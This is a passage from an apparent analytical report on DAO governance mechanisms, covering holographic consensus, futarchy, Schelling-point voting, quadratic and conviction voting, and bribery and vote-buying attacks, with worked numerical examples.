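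Suppose five proposals are boosted and a thief stakes 1,000 GEN on a proposal to send himself the treasury. A predictor who notices can stake up to 151 GEN against it, worth $100 at GEN's highest market price, without pushing the ratio of stakes for and against below the boosting threshold. If she stakes the full amount and the members vote the proposal down, she gains 377 GEN ($249 at the same price) from the thief's stake, and the DAO gets the other 623 GEN.

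If Erin stakes 152 GEN instead, the proposal returns to the queue. This is much safer for the treasury, but if the proposal expires there, she earns nothing and loses the fee. An opponent who wants to make money should therefore stake little enough to let a dangerous proposal reach the easier vote, and hope that the members vote it down there.

Erin also has to expect members to turn up. If she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that too few will notice, betting against the thief loses money on average. With 1,000 GEN staked for the proposal and only the DAO's 250 against it, a supporter needs an 80 per cent chance of success to break even, so a small bet alongside the thief would be profitable on average. Predictors therefore lose their strong incentive to oppose a bad proposal if members aren't already alert.

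Opponents need money as well as attention. A thief who hopes to take $2 million can easily afford to stake 10,000 GEN, about $6,600. To keep his proposal in the queue, opponents have to stake about 3,770 GEN, or $2,500. They get this back if the proposal expires, but they need to have the tokens ready. If he stakes more and they cannot add enough in response, they may lose their whole stake.

In his talk *Exploiting Inattention & Optimism in DAOs*, Patka (2022) described an attack he had demonstrated on an oracle that brings the results of fee-free votes onto the blockchain so that software can carry them out. The attack worked because the oracle's other users had too little capital or were not paying attention. Opposing stakes in holographic consensus also depend on other users having enough capital and paying attention. Davó and colleagues cite Patka for the warning that someone could exploit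 boosting maliciously. However, the summary of the talk does not mention holographic consensus, so it is general evidence about defences that rely on other users, not a test of the Genesis Protocol.

### A forecast that helps to cause its result

Unlike an ordinary forecast, such as a bet on tomorrow's rain, a bet on a DAOstack proposal can affect the outcome by changing the rule that decides it. In the imaginary DAO, a grant with 45,000 votes for and 15,000 against expires in the queue but passes comfortably once boosted, even though its merits and supporters are the same in both cases.

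The predictor must therefore judge whether the proposal will pass *if enough people bet on it*, which depends partly on what she expects other predictors to do. Suppose Carla and David have 400 GEN each and the boost requires just over 622. Both believe that a boosted vote would have a 90 per cent chance of passing. If both stake, each expects to gain 72.5 GEN, or $48 before costs. If only one stakes, the proposal expires, and that person pays a fee, gains nothing and has tokens locked up for up to 45 days.

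This game has two Nash equilibria. Carla should stake if she expects David to stake, and stay out if she expects him to stay out. The proposal will probably pass if both stake, and will expire if neither does. In each equilibrium, her expectation turns out to be correct. A proposal can therefore fail because predictors expected it to go unnoticed, even though each of them thought the members would approve it.

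Circularity also makes the predictors' success hard to judge. Suppose nine out of ten of a DAO's proposals would win a relative-majority vote. Predictors who chose proposals at random would then be right 90 per cent of the time. A test of predictors' skill would have to compare the proposals they boosted with others that went to the same kind of vote without their help.

The circularity is limited because a boost adds no votes. Supporters still need more votes than opponents, so a proposal that most active members dislike will fail however much is staked on it. The effect is strongest for proposals with a few supporters and hardly any active opponents, such as routine business or an attempted theft that members haven't noticed.

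### How a minority could use a boost

Suppose a group holds 20,000 units of reputation out of 1,000,000 and wants to pay itself $50,000. If the proposal needs an absolute majority, the group has no chance without outside help. If the proposal is boosted, the group needs fewer than 20,000 votes against it during the seven days of voting. The group can give the proposal a dull title, submit it when members are busy with other proposals, and stake on it.

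The bet does provide some protection. If no other proposals are boosted, an attempt puts $166 at risk at GEN's highest market price. If 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeded, which was enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile under a random jury, the group would lose about $116 per attempt. If members missed 1 attempt in 100, the group would gain about $337 per attempt. To make the attack unprofitable, members would have to miss fewer than about 1 attempt in 300.

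A larger prize or a lower GEN price can raise this requirement. An attack on the whole $2 million treasury would break even if it succeeded about once in 12,000 attempts. At CoinMarketCap's last known price, 251 GEN cost $7, so the $50,000 attack would be profitable if it succeeded more than once in about 7,000 attempts. A DAO that sets its minimum stake in GEN and never revises it becomes cheaper to attack as the token loses value.

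Members who do notice may still choose not to vote. *Perils of current DAO governance* (2024) argues that because voters must pay a transaction fee, small and medium-sized holders have an economic incentive to abstain when wealthy holders are on the other side. DAOstack's reputation is not for sale, but its voters paid fees too. Etherscan lists a vote on 24 September 2020 that cost 0.0464 ether, or nearly $8 even at the January price. If 200 members with 100 units each vote against the group's request, they produce a tie, which is enough to defeat it. Together they spend about $1,500 to save the DAO $50,000, but each of them pays nearly $8 for a vote that makes no difference unless nearly all the others vote too.

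The quiet ending period prevents the group from winning by surprise in the last hour, because opponents have at least two days to respond after the lead changes. They can use that time only if someone is watching the proposal. If nobody votes against it, the lead never changes again and the request passes on schedule.

Staking against the proposal can help only before it is boosted, and after that only votes can stop it. The cheapest defence is one member who has more reputation than the group, checks boosted proposals at least every two days, and is willing to pay $8 to vote no.

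## Models of other designs: decision markets, rewards for agreement and priced votes

Holographic consensus pays predictors for forecasting the outcome of a vote, so even a perfect forecast is only as good as the voters' judgment. Other designs reward people for forecasting a policy's effects, reward voters for agreeing with one another, or make each additional vote more expensive.

### Betting on what a policy will do

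In 1999, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described markets for advising on decisions. He later named their use in government *futarchy*. In *Futarchy*, Hanson explains that citizens would still vote on what they want, and their representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise that measure. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would increase expected welfare.

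Hanson argues that governments often adopt harmful policies that informed people could have warned them about, and that betting markets are good at collecting what such people know. Racetrack odds, for example, improve on the predictions of racing experts, and betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. Unlike racetrack odds, which don't determine which horses run, the forecasts in futarchy determine which policies are adopted.

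A DAO already has one possible measure of success, the price of its token. Strnad suggests that for "economic DAOs" the right decision is arguably the one that maximises this price. This measure would suit an exchange better than a cooperative whose members also care about things the price doesn't reflect.

The bets use a method that Hanson illustrates in *Conditional Markets*. A trader splits a dollar into a pass-dollar, worth $1 if the DAO approves a proposal, and a fail-dollar, worth $1 if it doesn't. She can split a token the same way. People then trade pass-dollars for pass-tokens in one market and fail-dollars for fail-tokens in another. When the DAO decides, the claims on the outcome that didn't happen become worthless, which cancels every trade made with them.

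Suppose the imaginary DAO's token sells for $2 and the developers want their $500,000 grant, which costs 50 cents per token. Ana studies the plan and concludes that the work will add 60 cents per token, which would raise the price to $2.10 after the cost of the grant. Pass-tokens cost $2.05 and fail-tokens $2.00. She buys 1,000 pass-tokens with $2,050 in pass-dollars. If the grant passes and she is right, she makes $50. If it fails, she redeems her fail-dollars and gets the $2,050 back. Many designs also require the pass price to exceed the fail price by some margin. With a margin of 2 per cent, the grant needs a pass price of at least $2.04, so it passes at $2.05.

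This gives Ana a much better reason to read the plan than voting does. A member with 100 tokens could expect to gain about 4 cents from an hour's reading before a vote. If Ana thinks the grant has a 60 per cent chance of passing, she expects to earn $30, and can earn more by betting more. Members who know nothing about the grant can stay out without harming the result. But Ana needs someone to trade with, and she has to leave $2,050 in the market until the DAO decides.

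### Correct prices that give bad advice

Suppose a committee makes a DAO's decisions and uses the two markets only for advice. The token is worth $2.00, or $1.40 if the DAO's biggest customer has left. The committee knows whether the customer has left, while traders put the chance at 50%. An advertising budget would add 10 cents to the token's value either way, but the committee will approve it only if the customer has left. Traders who understand this will pay $1.50 for pass-tokens and $2.00 for fail-tokens. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but comparing them suggests that the budget would lower the token's value by 50 cents, when it would actually raise it by 10 cents.

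Hanson calls this problem *decision selection bias*. In this example it disappears if the decision depends only on the prices, because approval then gives no information about the customer. Pass-tokens would be worth $1.80 and fail-tokens $1.70, and the 10-cent difference would equal the value the budget adds.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post, was an early statement of the objection that conditional markets don't measure causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compares the markets' prices to health statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer and thinner and smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little. Statisticians write P(A|B) for the chance of A when they observe B, and P(A|do(B))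 for its chance when someone brings B about. Conditional markets estimate P(A|B), but decision-makers need P(A|do(B)).

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. In one example, two coins each have a contract that pays $1 for heads. After trading ends, someone flips the coin with the more expensive contract, and buyers of the other contract get refunds. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails, so A is the better choice. But if traders may discover the truth about B before the market closes, a contract on B is worth more. If they learn that B always lands heads, the price rises and the buyer wins $1, but if they learn that it always lands tails, the price falls and the buyer gets a refund.

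If the truth always comes out before the market closes, the early prices are wrong but the final choice is right. However, the market can close first. In a version that Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), someone draws a random number from 1 to 30 every day. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number changes nothing.

The closing and the news are therefore equally likely to come first. If the market closes first, a contract on B has a 59 per cent chance of paying. If the news comes first, its buyer gets either a dollar or a refund. The fair price *U* satisfies

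U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U)

which gives about 74 cents. B's contract therefore costs more than A's, and the market picks the worse coin whenever it closes before the news. Here the mistake costs only one percentage point. But under the same rules, traders would still pay more for B if its chance of heads were only 43 per cent.

Changing the payout formula can't fix this as long as buyers get refunds when the price ends below some cutoff. Dynomight proves this by comparing two sets of beliefs that agree about every case in which the bet goes ahead but differ about the cases in which it doesn't. Under any formula, a trader has the same reason to bid with either set of beliefs, although the two sets imply different values for the policy.

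### How defenders reply

Hanson accepts the calculations but considers the flaw minor because a designer can avoid it. The bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone decides afterwards. Hanson would announce the decision time shortly beforehand and let people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, each day's market can offer three options: choose coin A now, choose coin B now, or wait. A bet on "B now" pays only if the flip happens before any more news arrives, so it is worth 59 cents, less than A's 60.

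In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson adds that he deliberately chose a worst case to illustrate the problem, and that serious distortions are rare across the other correlations he plots. He also recommends paying more for information just before the DAO measures prices, to draw out news that might otherwise arrive during the measurement period.

One reader of Dynomight's essay defended the market's ranking of options, but not its exact prices. A bettor risks little by overpaying for a policy that will probably lose, because she gets a refund if it does. As the policy comes close to winning, a refund becomes unlikely, so she has a reason to sell. On this view, the prices of policies unlikely to win are unreliable, but the leading policy may still be the best one. Dynomight replied with the example of the two coins, which the market ranks in the wrong order. The reader's argument works if a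 bid can put a policy into effect before anyone learns more, which is the condition Hanson wants to create.

DAOs may find that condition hard to meet, because proposers often choose when to submit. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives the example of a $600,000 advertising campaign. The campaign would be worth $1.2 million if a major exchange joined in, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and $100,000 otherwise, so the expected loss is $280,000. If the proposer submits it before the exchange has answered, pass-tokens trade at a premium, because traders expect the proposal to pass mainly if the answer is yes. This does no harm if the answer arrives before the market closes, since the DAO then pays for the campaign only if it is worthwhile. If the market closes first, the premium can cause a losing campaign to be approved.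 According to the post, the effect is nonetheless self-limiting, because the chance that a bad campaign will pass makes pass-tokens less valuable.

Precise timing also doesn't eliminate traders' private information. Suppose traders all expect the DAO to approve a lavish conference only when business is good. Those who know that sales are up then buy pass-tokens, and approval does become a sign of good business. Someone who sells pass-tokens because the conference is wasteful loses money if it goes ahead, since the same good sales raise the price. Hanson's remedy assumes that people with information trade until the price reflects all of it, which requires money as well as knowledge.

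### Why honest forecasts may require a random choice

Traders in the coin example bid what the contracts are worth to them, but traders may also have a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market estimates are 60 per cent for developer A and 80 per cent for developer B, but an expert believes the true figures are 70 and 80.

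Suppose the manager pays the expert $10,000 times any improvement in a forecast's squared error. If the expert raises A's forecast to 70 per cent and the manager hires A, she gains $700 if A finishes on time and loses $1,300 otherwise. Given her own beliefs, she expects to gain $100 on average. But if she reports honestly, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved B's forecast. If she also lowers B's forecast to 69 per cent, the manager hires A and she expects to earn $100, with no penalty for the false forecast because it is never tested unless B is hired.

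The payment formula would work in an ordinary prediction market because it is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting exactly what she believes. Chen and colleagues credit the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm with first formalising why this fails when a forecast guides a decision. A manager can pay a lone expert so that she identifies the best option honestly. But in a market with several experts, no scoring rule makes honest forecasting each expert's best choice if the manager always picks the option with the best forecast.

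Chen and colleagues prove more generally that an honest report can be an expert's single best choice only if every option keeps some chance of being selected, whatever the experts forecast. If an option has no chance, beliefs about it cannot affect anyone's pay, so no payment can reward an expert for reporting them truthfully.

They also show that randomness is enough if the manager divides each payment by the chance that the chosen option had of being picked. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other one 10 per cent. An honest expert now has a 10 per cent chance of a payment ten times as large, so her forecast for A is again worth $100 on average. If she lowers her forecast for B to 69 per cent, she still expects $100 from A. But the manager may hire B anyway, so the lie costs her $121 on average, leaving her with a net loss of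 $21.

To keep the expert honest, the manager sometimes hires the less promising developer, which reduces the chance of finishing on time from 80 to 79 per cent. With less randomness, the possible payments are larger. If the manager hires the less promising developer only 1 per cent of the time, the expert's report on A could earn her $70,000 or cost her $130,000. As that chance approaches zero, the manager's largest possible loss grows without limit.

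Chen and colleagues assume that experts are risk-neutral, caring only about their average winnings. Many people would refuse a bet that might cost them $130,000, even if they would gain slightly on average. The model also assumes that experts have no payoffs outside the market, which excludes people like developer A's brother. Finally, it considers only one report at a time, but someone who reports repeatedly could mislead other experts first and profit from their mistakes later.

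Several proposals try to reduce the drawbacks of randomness or avoid it. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts decision markets to traded securities, which work more like ordinary financial assets than scored forecasts do. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast something observable for every option. A manager could give both developers a one-day test, pay for forecasts of both results, and then always hire the better candidate. The forecasts are useful only if the test resembles the job. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda for new governance mechanisms, still describes futarchy itself as inherently susceptible to the manipulation that Othman and Sandholm identified.

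Hanson suggests in *Decision Selection Bias* that a futarchy randomly reject about 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise accept. Cancelling a good change at random usually does much less harm than making a bad one. But if a proposal has a 40 per cent chance of winning in the market, it has a 60 per cent chance of an ordinary rejection and a 2 per cent chance of a random one. Random rejections are then only about 3 per cent of the cases that determine the fail price, so they can't correct it much.

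A reader of that post asked whether the bets would have to count only when the random draw makes the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* proposes something similar. In most cases the DAO would follow the market's recommendation and cancel the bets; otherwise it would choose at random and let them stand. This separates the bets from the recommendation but greatly reduces the reward. If the bets stand 5 per cent of the time and half of the random choices approve the grant, Ana's $50 profit is worth $1.25 on average. She would have to commit $2,050 and spend an hour reading to earn it.

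### Paying voters to agree

Some questions, such as whether a developer delivered the website she promised, have no later price or event that could settle a bet. For these, a DAO can ask a group of people and pay those who give the most common answer. This is called Schelling-point voting, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people in the 1950s where they would meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many picked Grand Central Station at noon. The method relies on the truth being a similarly obvious choice.

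Kleros, an online dispute-resolution service, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and a larger stake gives a better chance of selection. Jurors who agree with the final ruling earn fees and share the deposits of those who don't. UMA, which supplies facts to blockchain software, calls a vote only if someone disputes a proposed answer. Its token holders then submit secret votes and reveal them afterwards, so they can't simply copy each other. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake.

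In a simplified Kleros case, three jurors decide whether the website meets its specification. Each juror in the majority receives $10. A juror in the minority loses $20, which the other two divide. One juror's payoffs are then:

| The other two vote | She votes "delivered" | She votes "not delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "delivered" | +$10 | −$20 |
| One each way | +$20 | +$20 |
| Both "not delivered" | −$20 | +$10 |

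The payoffs in the table don't depend on whether the website works. If the other two voters agree, she does best by voting with them, so three votes of "delivered" form a Nash equilibrium, as do three votes of "not delivered". If she thinks each of the others has a chance *p* of voting "delivered", voting "delivered" earns her an expected 30 × (2*p* − 1) dollars more than voting "not delivered", so it is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half.

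Suppose Ana finds a subtle fault that means the developer hasn't met the specification, and believes each of the other jurors has a 70 per cent chance of missing it. She expects to earn $11.50 by voting "delivered" and to lose 50 cents by voting honestly, so her careful work has given her a reason to hide what she found. If nine out of ten disputes end in "delivered", a juror can also vote that way without opening the evidence and usually get paid.

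Kleros allows appeals to a larger jury and pays jurors according to the last ruling. Ana can then expect to be paid for voting honestly if she thinks somebody will appeal and the next jury will find the fault. In this model, truthful voting is therefore an equilibrium if voters can find the truth with reasonable effort and expect most others to report it. There are other equilibria, and someone who can bribe voters or announce a large block of votes may shift everyone's expectations to one of them.

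Voters must also have enough at stake across all the questions they answer. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) models staked voters who settle prediction markets. For a single market that divides a fixed reward among its voters, it proves that a simple procedure always finds an equilibrium, though too few voters may take part to make the market safe. Markets that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, because the same stake may back too many of them. In one example, each of two markets places a load of 3/5 on a voter's stake, below the limit of 1. Voting in both is an equilibrium, so every voter is acting rationally, but the combined load is 6/5. This matters for services like UMA, whose voters use the same tokens to settle many markets, including some whose outcomes traders have contested.

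### Lists that token holders police

Token-curated registries apply the same idea to lists, such as a list of trustworthy auditors. Mike Goldin of the blockchain company ConsenSys set out the standard design in 2017. An applicant deposits tokens and joins the list if nobody challenges the application. Anyone can challenge it by depositing the same amount, and token holders then vote. The loser's deposit goes partly to the winner and partly to holders who voted with the majority.

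Holders are supposed to vote carefully because a good list attracts readers, readers attract applicants, and applicants have to buy tokens. But a small holder receives little of this benefit. Suppose there are 1,000,000 tokens worth $2 each, the deposit is 100 tokens, and half of the loser's deposit goes to the winner while the majority voters share the other half in proportion to their votes. If 5,000 tokens vote on the winning side, a holder who voted with 100 earns one token, or $2, which doesn't pay for an hour of checking an auditor's record. In the original design, voters in the minority lost nothing, so she could guess which side would win without risking any tokens.

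Challengers also need to be fairly confident. Erin gains 50 tokens if she wins and loses 100 if she doesn't, so a challenge is worthwhile only if she has more than a two-thirds chance of success, even before counting her time. Questionable applicants can therefore get onto the list unopposed.

Voters may profit from rejecting a good applicant. For example, if the rejection reduces the total value of the tokens by $5,000, a holder with 100 tokens loses 50 cents but gains $2 from the applicant's deposit. The design works only if holders with enough votes care more about the list's future than about the next deposit, and if outsiders want to use the list.

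Registries attracted a lot of interest in 2017 and 2018 but never became a common way to run lists. Civil, the best-known project, planned to have token holders decide which newsrooms met its standards of journalism. Its first token sale in 2018 fell far short of its $8 million minimum, so Civil refunded the buyers. The project closed in 2020. Kleros also uses deposits and challenges for its own lists, but randomly chosen jurors decide the disputes and earn a fee for looking at the evidence.

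### Votes that get more expensive

An ordinary vote counts the same whether the voter stands to lose $9 or $9,000. Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care by buying votes. Buying *n* votes costs *n*² dollars, so the first vote costs $1, the second another $3 and the third another $5.

Suppose five members would each gain $100 from a proposal and a sixth would lose $900. A majority vote would approve it five to one, although the group would lose $400 overall. Under quadratic voting, assume each extra vote changes the chance of winning by 2 percentage points. A vote is then worth $2 to each supporter, who buys one for $1 but not a second for $3. A vote is worth $18 to the opponent, who buys nine, because the ninth costs $17 and a tenth would cost $19. The proposal loses nine to five. The opponent pays $81 and the supporters pay $5 in total, and the group can divide the $86 equally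 among its members.

Because the cost is the square of the number of votes, the price of one more vote rises in proportion to the number already bought. Someone with nine times as much at stake therefore buys about nine times as many votes, so the vote total approximately reflects the sum of voters' gains and losses. If every vote cost the same, a few people with very strong interests would buy nearly all of them.

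The mathematician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl proved that quadratic voting works in large groups if each person knows what the decision is worth to her, these values are independent of one another, and everyone buys the number of votes that maximises her expected gain. As the group grows, the expected loss from wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as a share of what is at stake. The chance that one person with an extreme interest will buy enough votes to overturn what the others want is small and also shrinks.

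People also have to judge how likely their votes are to change the result. If the opponent thinks each vote has a 1 in 450 chance of doing so, a vote is worth $2 to him and he buys only one. The proposal then passes, even though he stands to lose $900 from it. Errors that affect everyone equally do less harm, because they change all purchases in the same proportion. In a large DAO, the true chance that a vote changes the result is tiny, so a strictly rational member may buy almost no votes, and someone who enjoys making a point can outvote her.

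On a blockchain, the more serious difficulty is that one person can use many accounts. Nine votes cost $81 if one account buys them all, but only $9 in total if nine accounts buy one each. With $81 and 81 accounts, the opponent could buy 81 votes. Quadratic voting therefore requires a way to ensure that each person uses only one account. Most token votes don't need this, because splitting 1,000 tokens among ten accounts doesn't create extra votes.

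Collusion defeats the pricing even if everyone's identity is known and no one makes a false statement. If the five supporters agree to count one another's gains, and keep to the agreement, each values an extra vote at $10 instead of $2. Each then buys five votes for $25, and the proposal passes 25 to 9. The supporters come out well ahead, but everyone taken together still loses $400.

### Support that grows with time

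Conviction voting replaces the deadline with a gradual build-up of support. It comes from Michael Zargham and the engineering firm BlockScience, and DAOs mainly use it to divide a shared budget. Each day, a proposal's score is the number of tokens currently supporting it plus a fixed fraction of the previous day's score. The proposal passes when its score reaches a threshold, which is higher for larger requests.

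Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and holders of 3,000 tokens support a request for $5,000 that needs a score of 20,000. The score is 3,000 after one day and 5,700 after two, and it passes 20,000 on the eleventh day. It can never exceed 30,000, so the same supporters could not pass a larger request that needs 60,000. If they switch to another proposal, the old score fades and the new one starts from zero. This rewards members for keeping their support in one place, unlike vote escrow, which gives more votes to people who lock their tokens for longer.

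A small group can get modest projects funded without winning the attention of the whole DAO, and nobody can win by buying a large number of tokens an hour before a deadline. Persistent support is meant to show conviction, but it can also come from members forgetting about a proposal. Someone who supports a proposal and never returns adds as much to its score as someone who regularly reconsiders it and keeps supporting it.

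### What each design needs from people

| Design | Desired behaviour | Required assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Futarchy | Trade on a policy's effect on the agreed measure | Informed people have enough money to correct prices, and passing reveals nothing else that affects the measure |
| Decision market with random choice | Forecast every option honestly | Experts care only about average winnings, and the DAO will sometimes choose the worse option |
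| Schelling-point voting | Find and report the truth | Voters can afford to check and expect most others to be honest |
| Token-curated registry | Challenge and reject bad entries | Holders value the list's future above the next deposit |
| Quadratic voting | Buy votes in proportion to what is at stake | Each person uses one account, judges her influence correctly and acts alone |
| Conviction voting | Keep supporting the projects that matter most | Members reconsider their support as circumstances change |

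## Formal results on bribery and outside payoffs

Most of the models so far leave out anyone who would pay to change the result. If someone does offer to pay, rational participants can endanger the DAO, because they respond to a bribe as readily as to the rewards its designer set up.

DAOstack's white paper gives the example of a fund that holds $100 million, in which a majority of the votes costs $60 million. Whoever buys the majority can vote to send themselves the whole treasury, and makes $40 million even though their tokens are worthless afterwards.

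The attack in this example is profitable because half the votes control all the money, even though the fund isn't underpriced. If half the tokens cost $60 million, all of them are worth about $120 million, which is more than the treasury. At a constant price, the attack is profitable whenever the tokens together are worth less than twice the treasury. In the imaginary DAO, a majority costs about $1 million and controls a $2 million treasury. Heavy buying would raise the price, but the attack would stay profitable until the average price doubled.

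Holders who learn of the plan may even sell for less. Ana's 100 tokens are worth $200 if the buyer fails and nothing if he succeeds. If she thinks he has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding whether or not she sells, keeping them is worth $80 to her, and she should accept an offer of $100.

In the white paper's other example, the proposer needs no capital and offers to divide the treasury among the holders who vote for the proposal. If it passes with 600,000 of the imaginary DAO's tokens in favour, each of them earns $3.33. Ana gets $333 if she voted yes and nothing if she voted no. As more holders accept, the proposal becomes more likely to pass and Ana risks more by refusing. She gains by accepting even if her votes decide the result, because a bare majority would collect almost $4 per token. She would want to block the proposal only if the DAO were worth more than twice its treasury as a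 going concern. If everyone accepts, they all get back $2 per token and the DAO has no money left.

Requiring an absolute majority doesn't stop either attack, because both win one. DAOstack's non-transferable reputation prevents an attacker from buying a majority, but it doesn't prevent an existing majority from dividing the funds among its members. According to CryptoCoinsNews' *Ethereum DAO Critics Call for a Moratorium*, TheDAO had curators who could refuse to approve a payment address, mainly in case a bloc with 53 per cent of the votes tried to award itself all the funds.

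### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

Schelling-point voting, which pays voters for agreeing with the majority, is open to a more unusual attack. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin describes the attack in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credits it to Andrew Miller. *P* is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

Suppose 101 voters decide whether a developer delivered a website, and in fact she didn't. Voters in the majority earn $10 and the others earn nothing. An attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes "delivered", but only if "delivered" loses. A voter's earnings are then:

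| Majority | She votes "not delivered" (true) | She votes "delivered", no bribe | She votes "delivered", with bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not delivered" | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| "Delivered" | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Unless her own vote decides the majority, she now earns more by voting "delivered" whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant choice. Even a voter who is sure that the attack will fail should join it, since she then expects to collect the $11. If everyone reasons this way, "delivered" wins and the attacker owes nothing. He only has to convince voters that he would pay. He can do this by locking $550 in a smart contract, which covers the maximum of 50 people on the losing side, and he can take the money back afterwards.

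One of several defences Buterin considers is to require large deposits from voters and confiscate the minority's when the vote is close. If each deposit is $1,000, the attacker has to promise more than $1,010 per voter and lock up over $50,500. This excludes attackers without that much capital, but an attacker who succeeds still pays nothing.

Another defence lets each round of voting decide whom to reward for the previous one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round as well. The attacker can get around this by paying everyone in one distant round. Voters who expect that payment have a reason to cooperate in all the rounds before it, so corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one.

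Voters could also try to exploit the attacker. If 51 vote honestly and 50 take the bribe, the honest answer wins and the group earns $1,060 instead of $1,010. At that split, an honest voter gains nothing by switching, because she would tip the majority and earn the same $10. But if she expects at least one more honest voter, she can earn $11 by switching, and if she expects one fewer, she earns nothing by staying honest. The arrangement requires voters to know the count in advance and trust one another to keep to it.

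*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, is more optimistic, suggesting that the plain scheme may resist such attacks to some extent without these additions. If a rival briber who needs the true answer promises honest voters $12 if they lose, each voter would prefer to be in the minority, and lying would no longer be the dominant strategy. Neither briber could count on winning without paying, and each would have a reason to raise the offer.

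The post also mentions paying voters, as UMA does, in a token that would presumably lose value if the service gave a corrupt answer. This makes corruption costly to voters as a group, but a single small voter suffers the fall in price whichever way she votes.

### The price of a small vote

In ordinary elections, buying votes is usually a crime, a secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking how people voted, and sellers can't be sure the buyer will pay. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018), a post on the research blog Hacking Distributed, argues that blockchains remove most of these obstacles. A smart contract can hold the bribe and release it only on proof of the right vote, so neither side has to trust the other, and pseudonyms give both some protection from the law. A "Dark DAO" is a hidden cartel that buys votes this way without revealing how many votes it controls.

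Members who don't usually vote are the best people to buy votes from, because they are selling something they weren't using. For the member with 100 tokens, the expected gain from opposing a wasteful $500,000 grant was about 4 cents. If voting has no fees, she should accept 10 cents to support it. A buyer could get 50,000 votes from 500 such members for $50. If the grant then passed, those members would together lose $25,000.

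This means that spreading votes widely can make a group easier to corrupt, contrary to intuition. Suppose an attacker needs 51 per cent of the tokens to take the imaginary DAO's $2 million treasury. If two holders have 25.5 per cent each, each would lose $510,000 and either could block the attack by refusing a bribe, so together they should demand more than $1.02 million. If he instead needs 5,100 holders with 100 tokens each, each would lose $200. But if each thinks she has only a 1-in-100 chance of deciding the result, a bribe of just over $2 per holder is enough, or about $10,200 in total.

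The economist Eric Budish earlier put an upper limit on the cost of bribing the miners who maintain a blockchain, equal to what they expected to lose from a successful attack. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, shows that the true cost can be much lower. An attacker can arrange the attack so that each miner hardly affects the outcome, and most of the harm from a small miner's choice falls on others.

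### Measuring decentralisation by interests

The usual measures of decentralisation are based on how evenly a DAO's tokens are spread among accounts. They can count one owner with fifty accounts as fifty people, and they don't account for agreements between people. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, propose *voting-bloc entropy*, which measures how tokens are spread among groups with the same interests.

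In the version they use for their proofs, holders belong to the same bloc if they prefer the same outcome in every vote. Holders who stand to gain or lose no more than a small amount, ε, in any vote form a bloc of their own. The measure then depends on the largest bloc:

voting-bloc entropy = −log₂(tokens in the largest bloc / all tokens)

A DAO whose largest bloc has half the tokens scores 1, and one whose largest bloc has a quarter scores 2. If the imaginary DAO's biggest holder has 2 per cent of the tokens, a measure based on single holders gives 5.6. But if the 94 per cent who didn't vote on the grant are always indifferent, they form one bloc and the score is 0.09. Austgen and colleagues call this bloc the "inactivity whale". (A whale is a very large token holder.)

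The apathy theorem states that when token holders lose interest in voting, voting-bloc entropy falls or stays the same, provided the resulting apathetic bloc is at least as large as each bloc those holders came from. Suppose three blocs have 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the tokens. If both of the smaller blocs lose interest, they merge into an apathetic bloc of 60 per cent, and the score falls from 1.32 to 0.74. Without this condition, the score can rise. If a quarter of the largest bloc loses interest instead, the blocs have 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent, and the score rises to 1.74. Similarly, delegation can make a DAO more decentralised if it divides the apathetic bloc's voting power among many small delegates.

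Bribery has the opposite effect, because people who take the same bribe want the same result and so form one bloc. A briber could win over the whole inactivity whale, since anyone indifferent to the outcome should accept a small payment. The starting level of decentralisation also determines how many people he must bribe. A bloc with 40 per cent of the tokens needs to buy just over 10 percentage points more for an absolute majority, while a bloc with 5 per cent needs to buy over 45. An outsider facing 100 equal holders with separate interests has to bribe 51 of them.

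These theorems are stated in numbers of tokens and people, not dollars. Austgen and colleagues argue separately that many small holders cost less to bribe than a few large ones with the same total number of tokens, because each small holder has less influence. A centralised DAO is therefore vulnerable to a private deal among a few people, while a decentralised one is vulnerable to software that can pay thousands of people. They built a working prototype of such software, called a Dark DAO, but don't consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because today's DAOs are too centralised for an attacker to need one.

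Quadratic voting can help a briber. If *n* tokens carry √*n* votes, a whale with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes, while 100 members with 100 tokens each have 1,000 votes together. If quadratic voting doesn't make those members care more about the result, a briber can buy ten times the whale's votes with bribes just large enough to sway small holders who care little about the result.

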